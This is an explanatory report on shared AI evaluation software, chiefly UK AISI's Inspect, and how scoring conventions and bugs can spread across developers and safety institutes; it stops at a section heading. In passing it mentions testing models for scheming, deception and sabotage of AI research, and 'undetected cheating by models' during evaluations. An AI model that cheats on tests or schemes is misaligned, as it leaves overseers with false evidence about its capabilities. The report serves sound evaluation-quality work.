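# Shared open-source frameworks for testing AI models, and whether testers who share them share their errors

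## What an evaluation framework does and what testers share when they use the same one

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives a model a problem, lets it work, and grades the result. AI companies run evaluations throughout development to find out what a new model can do, including whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Government safety institutes and nonprofit organisations run them too. The results inform decisions about a model's release and safeguards.

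An evaluation framework is the software that gives tasks to a model, runs the model's tool calls, scores the results and keeps the log. A single evaluation can include hundreds of problems, each attempted several times, with the model running commands on a computer for minutes or hours. Companies, governments and nonprofits increasingly use the same framework, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, which is free and open source. If a company and a government institute both use it to test the same model and get the same result, it is unclear how much the second result adds to the first.

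The word "harness" can be confusing because people use it for two different things. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "evaluation harness" for the framework and "agent harness" for the prompts, tools and control loop that turn a model into an agent. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" alone for the prompts, tools and loop. "Agent scaffold" is a less ambiguous name for this second meaning.

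### One attempt from start to finish

Capture the flag is a cybersecurity exercise in which the player has to find a secret string, the flag, on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* for Inspect builds a small evaluation out of such exercises. The full version, which has 78 challenges according to its *InterCode* page, is in Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests. In one challenge, the model learns that it can read a file named unpackme.flag.py, that the file contains the flag, and that its answer must have the form picoCTF{...}.

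The attempt starts with the dataset, a table whose rows each hold a problem and a reference answer, in this case the true flag. The framework takes one row, starts a sandbox (an isolated container that looks to the model like an ordinary Linux machine) and copies the challenge files into it. The scaffold then sends the model its first prompt. In the *Tutorial* the scaffold is an agent called react(), which comes with Inspect, and the prompt describes the model as a capture-the-flag player with a command line and a Python interpreter. If the model replies with a command to print the file, the framework runs the command inside the sandbox, the scaffold adds the output to the conversation, and the model gets another turn. This continues until the model submits the correct flag, has made three wrong submissions, or reaches the conversation's message limit, which is 30 in the *Tutorial*.

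The scorer is the code that then grades the model's answer. The *Tutorial* uses one called includes(). According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers*, it looks for the reference answer anywhere in the model's output and ignores capitalization by default. A match counts as 1 and anything else as 0. This crude rule suits flags fairly well, since a model is unlikely to write a string like that by accident. But it would also pass an answer that listed ten candidate flags, including the right one.

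A metric then averages the verdicts. When the maintainers of Inspect Evals ran the 78 challenges in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 0.936 (73 flags out of 78) and GPT-5.1 had 0.897 (70 flags). The maintainers left out a preview of Gemini 3 Pro because many of its attempts were still unfinished after 40 minutes. The denominator, the number of attempts averaged, also depends on choices. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, a wrong answer stays in the denominator, while an attempt on which the scoring code crashed drops out if the run continues.

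Finally, the log keeps the settings, the verdicts and a full transcript of messages, tool calls and results. Anyone who doubts a result can use the log to check what the model did, or apply a different scorer to the saved answers without running the model again.

### Framework, task suite and scaffold

In that example, Inspect is the framework, the 78 challenges with their files and flags are the task suite, and react() is the scaffold. Testers can share any of these without sharing the others, and a score depends on all three. Google DeepMind had earlier tested its models on the same benchmark, with a somewhat different selection of challenges and a scaffold that offered only a command line. Its best result, according to Inspect Evals, was 24 of 81 flags (30%), for Gemini Ultra 1.0. The model, the scaffold and the tasks all changed between that result and the 94% of February 2026. Better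 models probably explain most of the gain, but the two percentages alone are not enough to show it.

The scorer belongs partly to the framework and partly to the task suite. The framework supplies the code for includes(), while the suite determines whether to use it and what reference answer it looks for. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks* page, a user can replace the scaffold with one command-line option, but must write code to replace the dataset, the scorer or the metrics. So a tester who installs a public suite and uses their own scaffold will still grade answers the same way as the suite's other users, unless they write code to change the scoring.

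Errors can get in at each of these places. The changelog of Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a suite of 13 capture-the-flag challenges that Google DeepMind designed, has good specimens:

- In the tasks, one prompt asked the agent to find an administrator's "password hash" (a scrambled form of a password) when the flag was the password itself, in plain text. An agent that followed the instruction literally would have gone looking for something else. The maintainers corrected the prompt in May 2026.
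- In the scaffold's settings, the number that should have capped the agent's messages went into the slot for the number of submissions. With the default value, that allowed 50 guesses. The mistake apparently lasted about ten days, since the suite had only just moved to the agent in question.
- In the scorer, the maintainers changed what happens when the code cannot read the true flag from the sandbox. Previously the scorer raised an error. Since February 2026 it has marked the answer incorrect, so that a broken sandbox looks like a failure by the model.

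The changelogs of this suite and the InterCode suite also share an entry with the same date. Both suites had used an older default agent that looped until it ran out of messages if a content filter kept cutting off the model's replies. The suites have different challenges, but both had the flaw because it was in the scaffold.

Framework bugs are harder to illustrate from a changelog because they can leave no visible trace. *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) describes one in a 3,700-line framework that its authors built themselves. A mismatch between the framework's Python and Go code made it record every failed script as a success. Unit tests, integration tests and inspection of the outputs all missed the bug, and the builders found it only by examining the database. Building one's own framework evidently doesn't prevent bugs, but it makes another tester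 less likely to have the same one.

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of evaluation frameworks, describes a bug in a metric calculation that was discovered only when a user compared the output with published results. It points out that without an outside reference, people end up treating the framework's own output as the truth. The comparison exposed the bug because the published results did not contain it. If they had come from the same framework, they would have matched the user's output despite the bug.

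It is hard to say how common such faults are in general, but *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) tested cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of failure, from the wording of the prompt to the scoring, and found them in 34 of 120 checks. The effects can be large. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher then noticed that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because the tasks, grading and scaffold all changed, we can't tell how much each contributed.

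### Testing lines and common-cause errors

A developer tests its own new model. A government body such as the UK institute may also test it, and so may an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In this report, a "testing line" means any one of these testers.

The argument for having more than one tester is familiar from other industries. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) borrows a model from corporate risk management in which the "lines" are mostly departments of one company, and internal auditors, independent of management, check everyone else's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for verification by third parties with deep access to developers' unpublished information. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessors protect it against blind spots and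 "self-confirmation", and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists "methodological independence" among their contributions.

Most of this concerns the independence of people: who employs them, whom they report to and what they get to see. An evaluator can have plenty of that independence but little independence of method. In its 2025 post, OpenAI describes outside teams who "apply their own methods". In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators of capability to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable because many users will have Codex, and a stripped-down setup could make the model look weaker than it is. Evaluators remain free to add other scaffolds, but the request puts a scaffold that the developer wrote into tests that should serve as a check on the developer.

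The same playbook gives the main reason to share a framework. To claim that one model beats another, testers have to hold the tasks, the scoring and the budget fixed, or the gap may come from the setup. OpenAI cites METR's measurements as an example of this done properly. But when testers all hold the same things fixed, they cannot check those things by comparing their results.

A common-cause error is a single fault that makes two or more supposedly separate tests wrong in the same way. In an invented example, a developer and a safety institute each run the same 100 capture-the-flag tasks on a new model, using their own machines, staff and scaffolds but the same scorer. The model finds 40 of the flags, but in 25 of those cases it puts a full stop after the flag, and the scorer accepts only exact matches. Both testers report 15%, and each takes the other's figure as confirmation. Their agreement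 rules out some errors, such as a misconfigured machine at one of the two, but it is no evidence that the scorer works correctly. If the institute had written its own scorer without this fault, it would have reported 40%, and someone would have read the transcripts to explain the difference.

Anthropic similarly notes that if several repeated attempts within one evaluation fail because the machine ran short of memory, those failures are not independent. The same reasoning applies to different organisations that use the same framework.

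Testers who use the same framework can share faulty code, scoring conventions, and limits on elicitation. A scoring convention is a choice that reasonable people could make differently, such as counting an unreadable flag against the model. Inspect's model-graded scorers, for instance, use the model under test as its own grader unless the user names another. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as improving prompts, providing tools, picking the best of several candidate answers, and using an agent scaffold. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A scaffold that lacks a useful tool, or a budget that runs out early, limits what any tester who adopts it can observe.

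The three questions about the cases of shared testing are therefore whether sharing spreads bugs, scoring conventions, and limits on elicitation from one line of testing to another.

### Why the direction of an error matters

For a dangerous capability, a score that is too low is usually worse than one that is too high. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk once the model is in use. If the test understates the capability, it no longer gives an upper bound, and a developer may release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. An overstated score can cause delay and expense, but people are more likely to check it, because they have more reason to read the transcripts after an alarming result than after two low scores that agree.

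Limits on elicitation lower scores almost by definition, and the effect is no longer small. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. The institute's *More compute, more capability* reports a similar effect in measured results on its narrow cybersecurity tasks. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, it estimated that the best models could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, succeeding four times out of five. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that even when a score stops rising, the apparent limit may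 come from the test's own rules. If so, two institutes using the same rules would see the same plateau.

Bugs, by contrast, can push scores up or down. The misleading prompt, the looping agent and the unreadable flag in the Inspect Evals suites could all make a model look less capable. The 50 guesses could only raise its score, though probably not by much, since flags are hard to guess. The bug in *Position* inflated scores by recording failures as successes. On a test of hacking skill, that would have caused a false alarm, but on a test of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, it would make an unsafe model look safe.

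## Inspect and why developers, institutes and nonprofits adopted it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. The institute was less than a year old and had a little over 30 technical researchers. In its *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair explained the release by the need to coordinate across borders and institutions, and argued that open source could help academics, companies, governments and civil society do so. The report also mentions an agreement that the British and American institutes would "work interoperably" on safety testing. So AISI hoped from the start that other testers would use its software.

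### From one institute's tool to shared infrastructure

In November 2024 AISI launched Inspect Evals, the public collection of ready-made tests, with Arcadia Impact, which runs an AI safety engineering group, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, JJ Allaire, who created Inspect and then worked at AISI, complained that organisations had kept their versions of benchmarks to themselves, which led to duplicated work and a lack of peer review.

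The complaint about peer review is probably the best argument for convergence, because it concerns accuracy as well as cost. A private tool provides an independent check, but that check may be unreliable if only the tool's builders read its code. The home-built framework in *Position* was wrong even though it was separate from everyone else's.

More than 50 contributors had added to Inspect by that point, including AI companies and other safety institutes. By 2026 there were over 240, and Inspect Evals had grown from "dozens" of evaluations to more than 200. Both figures come from UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, which introduced a guide to everything else the institute needs in order to test models. The Playbook has five parts:

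- Evaluate covers Inspect itself.
- Isolate covers the containment of code that nobody should trust.
- Connect covers the software between researchers and the companies whose models they call, which lets an organisation audit those calls and control their cost.
- Run covers the researchers' own machines and data.
- Scale covers the hosting of large open-weight models on supercomputers.

AISI again published to reduce duplicated work, since every team that attempts serious evaluation has had to build most of this from scratch. It invites organisations to use the Playbook as a reference design for "building their own AISI". Testers would then share the machines the framework runs on as well as the framework itself. This is a possibility, not a known case. AISI also encourages people to take single components, so the copies may end up fairly different.

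Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops companion tools. One of them, Inspect Scout, is a tool for analysing transcripts, according to its package page, Meridian Labs' *Transcript Analysis for AI Agents*. According to *Transect* (2026), a paper on how to observe agents over long tasks, Inspect and Scout provide the basic means of recording, scanning and querying runs, including with language models. Reading transcripts helps with shared errors, because a transcript can reveal a fault that the score conceals. But if two testers use the same language model with the same instructions to read their transcripts, they may both miss the same fault.

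UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists a dozen packages that work with Inspect, and some of them make testers' setups more varied. Inspect SWE, for example, lets a tester use Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI as the scaffold, and three other packages offer different kinds of sandbox. OpenBench, which provides more than 30 benchmarks, is also an Inspect extension, but because it has its own name, someone who checked an Inspect result against it might think they had consulted a different framework.

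### Who runs tests on Inspect

AISI says that Inspect powers "many" of its own tests of frontier models, which leaves room for others that run on something else.

METR used to have its own platform. An older job advert, *Senior Software Engineer*, describes Vivaria, METR's software for running tasks, and the METR Task Standard, its format for writing them. Inspect is now "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations, according to Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of METR's technical staff quoted in AISI's Playbook announcement. He adds that METR has built a cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to Inspect itself. Another METR advert, for an engineer to manage Inspect and a "cloud-native wrapper", is consistent with this. A wrapper adds code around Inspect without replacing it, so any bugs in Inspect remain.

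SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wants an engineer to run its biosecurity evaluations on frontier models with Inspect, including before the models are released. Its job advert, *Software Engineer, AI Safety and Biosecurity*, says the engineer should also flag odd behaviour and possible scoring problems for experts to review.

The evidence that other governments use Inspect is second-hand. AISI says that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools, but does not name them. *Inspect Evals*, a 2025 funding appeal by Arcadia Impact, lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, among the users of Inspect Evals, along with METR and the research organisation RAND. In a supporting statement, Michael Schmatz of AISI says that CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, on the public version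 in Inspect Evals. If that's right, CAISI also copied any faults the public version had at the time, and would not have received later corrections unless someone carried them over.

Arcadia Impact says testers also use the collection to check their own setups and results. Before a testing exercise, they run its benchmarks to verify that they have configured their systems correctly for a new model. During the exercise, they use the benchmarks to sense-check unusual results. Comparing a score with the expected one should catch a wrong setting on one tester's machine, but it may miss a fault in Inspect if the expected score also came from Inspect.

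### What the AI companies do with it

Among the large AI companies, Anthropic has the clearest link between Inspect and how it assesses its own models. In October 2025 it launched Petri, a tool that tests models for behaviour such as deception and sycophancy. An "auditor" model receives a short description of a scenario, invents a user and a setting, and talks to the model under test, by default for up to 30 turns. A "judge" model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each behaviour in a list. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the defaults now include more than 170 scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions.

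When Petri launched, The Decoder reported that it was based on Inspect. Anthropic says that Petri has been part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that AISI made Petri a major part of how it evaluates whether models tend to sabotage AI research. A developer and a government institute therefore both use a tool based on Inspect to look for misbehaviour in models.

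How much else the two have in common depends on their settings. Petri's users can write their own scenarios and scoring dimensions, and they choose which models act as auditor and judge. Two testers who did all of this separately would share mainly the software, while two who kept the defaults would also share ideas about which situations are worth testing and what counts as bad behaviour. The example command in the documentation uses one Claude model as the auditor and another as the judge, with an OpenAI model as the target, so anyone who copies it also relies on Claude to judge what is concerning.

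Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that it will "remain independent of any AI lab" and people will see its results as neutral. This is a good reason for the transfer, and it addresses the worry that a company could adjust a public test to suit its own models. The transfer makes Petri's ownership independent, but a scenario that Anthropic's researchers failed to think of in 2025 is still missing unless someone at Meridian, AISI or elsewhere thinks of it.

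Petri is also only one part of assessing how a model tends to behave, which is separate from testing whether it can break into a network or help make a weapon. Anthropic's account of Petri does not establish which framework the company uses for those capability tests, or how much Petri's results count in a decision to release a model.

The other companies have looser connections to Inspect, and it is easy to mistake these for adoption:

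- OpenAI took part in a collaboration that used Petri, according to The Decoder, and testers can run its Codex agent inside Inspect. Neither fact tells us which framework OpenAI uses for its own tests before a release.
- Google DeepMind's capture-the-flag challenges are in Inspect Evals, so other people can run them on Inspect, but DeepMind need not do so itself.
- Meta and xAI make models that Inspect can test. The UK AI Security Institute gives sample commands for Llama and Grok in its documentation, as it does for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models. This is support for a model, and its developer doesn't have to be involved.

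None of these connections shows that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI uses Inspect for the tests it relies on to decide whether to release a model. Third parties sometimes claim more. An online guide called *inspect_ai* says that "Anthropic, DeepMind, and Google" use Inspect for safety evaluations, but I would not put much weight on it, because it cites no document from any of them and lists DeepMind and Google as separate companies. It also says Inspect has institutional authority under the EU's AI Act, which is unlikely because Inspect is the British government's software and Britain is outside the EU.

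Some better evidence suggests that companies use Inspect internally, but it doesn't identify them. Allaire counted frontier AI companies among the early contributors, and companies seldom improve software they don't use. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), a paper by the Inspect Evals maintainers, lists technical teams that run internal evaluations among the collection's main audiences.

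The public evidence of shared software is clearer among the outside testers than between them and the companies they test. A bug in Inspect could affect AISI, METR and SecureBio at once without affecting a developer that uses in-house software.

### Apollo Research's reasons for giving up its own framework

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which roughly means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. It had built a lightweight framework for its own needs and run tens of thousands of samples on it. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, which it dates to November 2024, Apollo announced that after a three-month trial it would retire this framework and build all its new evaluations on Inspect. The post gives arguments for and against the switch.

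Apollo moved to Inspect partly because every evaluator has to run many tasks at once and build secure sandboxes, and it makes little sense for each of them to solve these problems alone. Apollo had also found it "quite painful" to rewrite its evaluations when sharing them with partners who used other frameworks. It expected a common framework to make it easier to discuss methods and compare code with other teams, and it wanted to support open-source tools in general.

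But Apollo would lose control over the design. Its own framework prioritized type safety (checks that catch mistakes such as passing text to code that requires a number), and Inspect at the time did not. Software built for many users is also more complicated than software built for one team, and can take longer to debug. New features might arrive late because Inspect's maintainers would have other users to serve. Moving Apollo's existing evaluations could take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

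The trial settled most of these doubts. Apollo ran into problems with Inspect but judged none of them fundamental. Allaire's team impressed Apollo by often answering complex questions within hours and adding many requested features by the next morning. AISI's later summary of the decision is slightly more flattering than Apollo's own post. It says that Apollo cited "features which would take us months to build ourselves", specifically secure sandboxes and tools for interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). In Apollo's post, these were features that it expected Inspect to add, so the decision rested partly on confidence in the developers. Apollo stayed with Inspect, and a later job advert, *Evals Software Engineer*, calls it the team's primary framework.

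These are sensible reasons for an organisation with few engineers. Apollo's list of drawbacks considers whether Inspect would slow it down or fail to meet its needs, but not whether the field would lose an independent cross-check if one more separately built framework disappeared. The omission is understandable, since Apollo gets most of the benefits of moving, while the loss affects whoever later has to decide whether two results confirm each other.

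Apollo had a chance to check the two frameworks against each other by running the same evaluation in both and investigating any difference. This is possible only while someone still maintains the old framework. Apollo was probably right to expect "new bugs to discover and fix", and such a comparison is one of the better ways to find them. It could also expose old bugs.

Apollo also argued that the benefits compound as more developers use the same framework. Wider use also increases the influence of the default settings, such as how the framework averages results or which model grades an answer when the user doesn't specify. When most outside evaluators use one tool, a poor default affects many sets of results instead of one. It can start to look like the normal way to measure a model, without anyone deciding that it should, because the published scores people compare themselves with were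 produced the same way. Testers can change the defaults, but they have one less reason to check them when their results agree with everyone else's.

The argument has limits, because a popular default gets more scrutiny than an obscure one, and everyone who updates gets the maintainers' improvements. Apollo also planned to work with Allaire's team on Inspect's type safety and configuration, so some strengths of Apollo's old framework may have survived in Inspect. How well this works depends on who maintains the code and how much time they have.

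### Who maintains the code and who pays

Inspect and Inspect Evals are separate projects with separate teams. Jay Bailey, the technical lead of Inspect Evals, clarified this in a forum comment and acknowledged that the structure was "pretty confusing".

Inspect's code is in the British government's account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. VIPS's *Inspect AI*, a guide to the framework, lists its licence as MIT, which allows anyone to copy, change and share the code. Testers may therefore alter their own copies, but a change reaches other users only if the maintainers accept it into the shared version. Allaire led the publicly funded work at AISI. He has since founded Meridian Labs, and Anthropic describes Inspect as one of Meridian's tools, while AISI continues to present it as AISI's. Meridian's introduction to Petri names AISI's Red Team as a partner in that project but does not mention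 a funder.

Inspect Evals' finances are better documented, at least for 2025, when money was tight. Arcadia Impact maintained the collection under contract to AISI, mostly with part-time contractors. It had asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff instead of one and a half, but got funding for 1.2 because of budget constraints and a new requirement to include VAT. The contract for September to November was worth £53,000. By Arcadia's estimate, this would pay for less than about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and proposed changes within a few days.

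Arcadia therefore asked for another $50,000 on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, and got it. Marius Hobbhahn, who manages Apollo's evaluations team, gave $10,000 from a budget he could distribute, and said a large funder ought to be paying hundreds of thousands or millions. Arcadia wrote that testers were using many of these evaluations in high-stakes situations that the original authors had not designed them for, such as tests before a model's release.

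The effect of thin staffing appears in feedback that Arcadia collected in September 2025 from six people at AISI and two at CAISI, and in earlier interviews with researchers elsewhere. Users did not fully trust the implementations and ran their own quality checks. The problems included crashes, badly configured tools that failed silently, and undetected cheating by models. Sometimes an update to software that an evaluation relied on changed how the evaluation worked without anyone noticing.

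When AISI and CAISI each check the same code, the second check can catch what the first one missed. Once both have adopted the same evaluation, these separate checks are much of their remaining protection against errors in it. Arcadia regarded them as wasteful duplication, and they do take extra time and work. A well-funded maintainer would catch more bugs before release, but users might then stop checking, and the bugs that got through would last longer.

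Bailey mentioned in his comment that a restructuring was under way, and by November 2026 Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks, had become the maintainer. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, still lists AISI as the package's author and labels the software a beta version.

The new maintainers accept code changes only from contributors they have approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload the logs that demonstrate it, and the maintainers will judge how serious it is and what caused it. Outsiders can still read the code and find bugs, but they can't submit fixes as open source usually allows, so how soon everyone gets a fix depends on a small team. Requiring logs does help the maintainers by giving them something to reproduce.

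People can add a new evaluation by listing it in a register that points to their own code. This saves Generality Labs some work, and it makes the quality of a listed test depend more on whoever wrote it.

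## How Inspect's scorers decide what counts as a failure

Some attempts at a test problem end in neither a right answer nor a wrong one, because the sandbox crashes, the model refuses to answer, or a grading model writes a verdict that the software can't read. A score of 60% on a test with 100 problems may therefore not mean 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Someone has to decide whether each unresolved attempt counts as a failure or doesn't count at all. Inspect's maintainers have made most of these decisions, and testers who use it share them unless they change a setting or write their own scoring code.

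### Verdicts, errors and unscored results

Under the UK AI Security Institute's scoring policy for Inspect, as in the capture-the-flag example, a wrong answer stays in the denominator, but an attempt drops out if the scoring code crashes and the run continues. Inspect also marks an attempt as unscored and excludes it when the scoring code runs properly but can't assign a score, for example because a grading model's reply contains no recognisable grade.

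An unreadable reply can therefore lower a model's score or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the model under test or the grading model wrote it. If a task requires an answer in the form "ANSWER: B" and the model under test writes a paragraph without that line, the built-in scorers mark it wrong. If the grading model omits the grade, Inspect leaves the attempt out of the score and doesn't retry the grading.

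This rule is sensible for most purposes. A grader's lapse isn't evidence about the model under test, and following format instructions is usually part of the task. If badly formatted answers were excluded, a model could raise its score by following the format only on easy questions.

The rule works less well for tests of dangerous capabilities. A model may be capable of something harmful even if it leaves "ANSWER:" out of its reply. Refusals cause a similar problem. Inspect has a separate label for empty replies and for refusals that the scorer detects, but by default it counts them as zero and keeps them in the denominator. A model that refused every question would therefore get the same score as one that got every question wrong. The default method of averaging repeated attempts also removes the label before calculating the metrics, so testers have to look at the individual results to distinguish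 refusal from inability.

Testers are less likely to miss errors, because by default Inspect stops the whole run at the first one. Stopping is inconvenient in a run with hundreds of long attempts, so testers can configure Inspect to retry, tolerate a certain number of errors, or continue regardless.

### How the denominator changes a score

In the scoring policy's example of four attempts, the first answer is right, the second is wrong, the scorer crashes on the third, and the grading model's verdict on the fourth is unreadable. If the run continues, Inspect divides one right answer by two scored attempts and reports an accuracy of 0.5. The results also list two scored attempts and one unscored attempt, but the crash appears only in the record of that attempt.

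Suppose the third attempt had instead hit an error earlier, while the model was still working. With the setting score_on_error turned on, Inspect grades whatever the model had done by then. If the scorer marks this partial work wrong, the attempt enters the denominator and the accuracy falls to 1/3. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* for Inspect, such scores were visible in the log but did not count in the metrics until version 0.3.248, of 17 July 2026. In earlier versions, the same run with the same setting would have produced an accuracy of 1/2.

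The effect can also be large in a bigger test. In an invented example, a grading model reads 100 answers and marks 40 right and 40 wrong, but its other 20 verdicts are unreadable. If the score leaves out those 20, it is 40 out of 80, or 50%. If it counts them as wrong, it is 40 out of 100, or 40%.

Neither figure is clearly correct. Grading the 20 answers by hand could give any score from 40% (all of them wrong) to 60% (all of them right). The 50% figure is right only if the 20 answers are correct about as often as the other 80. They may not be, because a grader could have more trouble with long or unusual answers, which could be better or worse than average. Counting all 20 as wrong gives the 40% figure. On a test of dangerous capabilities, that is the less cautious choice because it may understate what the model can do, so a careful tester would want to know that the score could be as high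 as 60%.

Inspect has used both conventions. Until version 0.3.245, of 8 July 2026, its model-graded scorers counted an unreadable verdict as a wrong answer. UK AISI changed this because grading failures were inflating the number of wrong answers. I think the change was an improvement, but the same answers from the same model on the invented test would have scored 40% in June and 50% in August. Two testers using the same version would get the same figure, whichever version they used.

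A similar change affects testers who use a panel of grading models that vote. Before version 0.3.262 (2 September 2026), the most common grade won, and the order of the graders settled ties. Now a grade needs a strict majority, and an attempt without one is left unscored. If a panel of two disagrees about 20 of 100 answers, all 20 now drop out of the score instead of being settled by the order of the graders. These are probably the borderline answers, so the new score describes the clearer cases. Testers can restore the old rule.

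The count of unscored attempts can understate how many grades are missing. Suppose a model tries the same problem twice, and the grader marks one attempt right and fails to grade the other. With the default averaging, Inspect gives the problem a 1.0 and reports one scored problem and no unscored ones. A tester who repeats every problem several times could lose many grades this way and still see a summary that looks complete.

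### Scoring bugs fixed between August and October 2026

The rules above are conventions that reasonable people could choose differently. Inspect's scorers have also had bugs, and UK AISI regularly documents corrections to them. The table lists eight of these bugs and shows whether each one raised or lowered scores on the tests it affected.

| Version and date (2026) | What happened before the fix | Effect on scores |
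|---|---|---|
| 0.3.253, 8 August | exact() ignored word order, so "world hello" matched "hello world" | Too high |
| 0.3.259, 16 August | Multiple-choice answers such as "A, B, and C", with a comma before "and", counted as no answer | Too low |
| 0.3.262, 2 September | pattern() marked every answer wrong if the search pattern had no capture group | Too low |
| 0.3.262, 2 September | Model-graded scorers accepted a malformed verdict such as "CI" as correct | Too high |
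| 0.3.264, 16 September | Multiple-choice scoring marked answer letters in bold or LaTeX wrong | Too low |
| 0.3.270, 25 September | f1() did not count repeated words | Either way |
| 0.3.273, 29 September | The wrong model could do the grading when one task ran on several models | Either way |
| 0.3.277, 6 October | exact() and f1() gave a perfect score when the reference answer was empty after clean-up | Too high |

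This is a selection, so we can't infer from the balance between high and low which kind is more common. The changelog also has entries on prompts, reasoning and truncation, which affect what a model does before anyone grades it.

The bug with bold letters is probably the most instructive. Chat models often use markdown, which makes a word bold by putting asterisks around it, or LaTeX, which puts mathematics between dollar signs. A model might therefore write its answer as \*\*B\*\* or \$B\$. A person would read either as B, but Inspect marked both wrong. A model that wrote plain letters lost no points, while one that put every answer in bold could have lost nearly all of them, so the bug could change the ranking of models as well as lower their scores. It also shows a weakness in the rule about whose output failed, because Inspect counted the asterisks as the model's mistake when the fault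 was in the code that read the answer.

Bugs are easier to notice when they produce obviously wrong scores. A capture group is the part of a search pattern, in parentheses, that marks the text to extract. A pattern without one produced a score of zero for every model, and whoever wrote the test would presumably have investigated. A bug that affects one answer in ten is more likely to go unnoticed, because the score still looks plausible.

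The "CI" bug arose in Inspect's model-graded scorers, which prompt a grading model to end with C for correct or I for incorrect. When a grader wrote "CI", giving both grades, Inspect counted the answer as correct. Inspect now leaves such attempts unscored.

In UK AISI's example test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the grader marks an answer correct if the model pushes back on the user's mistaken belief. A grade of "CI" on this test would make the model look safer than it was.

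The f1() scorer gives partial credit for overlapping words. It combines precision (the share of the words in the answer that also appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the words in the reference that also appear in the answer) as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "New York New York" and the model answers "New York". The old method ignores repeats, so both contain the same two words and the score is a perfect 1. The new method counts repeats, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and the score is 0.67. The correction can also raise a score. If the reference is "very very good" and the answer is "very very bad", the old method counts one shared word out of two and gives 0.5, while the new method counts two out of three and gives the same wrong answer 0.67. These examples are mine, but UK AISI also warns that scores can move in either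 direction.

The wrong-grader bug could raise or lower scores, depending on whether the model that did the grading was more lenient or stricter than the right one. It affected model-graded scorers only when the tester had set the grader's role option to "None" and ran one task on several models. But people often test several models together to compare them, and using the wrong grader could affect that comparison.

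Version 0.3.264 also corrected how two scorers handle faulty questions. The math() scorer used to drop an attempt silently if it couldn't read any of the reference answers, and choice() used to mark a multiple-choice question wrong if the question had no options. Neither problem was the model's fault. Both scorers now raise an error, which is more likely to make somebody repair the question.

### Which results the bugs affected

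The changelog doesn't show which published results, if any, these bugs affected. Finding out requires knowing which version of Inspect and which scorer a tester used, and whether the model's answers triggered the bug. Checking the answers requires the logs, which testers often don't publish.

Many tests of dangerous capabilities also use custom scorers, so a bug in f1() or the multiple-choice code wouldn't affect them. UK AISI's *Early insights from developing question-answer evaluations for frontier AI* recommends specific grading guidance for each question, with criteria that go beyond right and wrong. A capture-the-flag test may need a scorer that checks the sandbox for the true flag. The bugs in the table were therefore probably more common in tests of general knowledge and reasoning than in the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

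Custom scorers still share some of Inspect's code and default rules. Inspect applies the same rules about which outcomes enter the denominator as it does for built-in scorers, unless the scorer's developer changes them. A custom scorer that calls a grading model through Inspect's built-in functions also gets any bugs in those functions. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* says a scorer should return a verdict when an answer is wrong or badly formatted, and raise an error when the scorer's own inputs are invalid.

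Custom scorers don't always follow Inspect's own policy on errors. The Google DeepMind suite, for instance, counts it against the model when the scorer can't read the flag, which is the reference answer. Under Inspect's policy that should probably be an error, because a missing reference answer is a defect in the test. The suite's convention is worse than Inspect's for measuring a dangerous capability, and everyone who runs the suite uses it.

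### How much scoring can change a result

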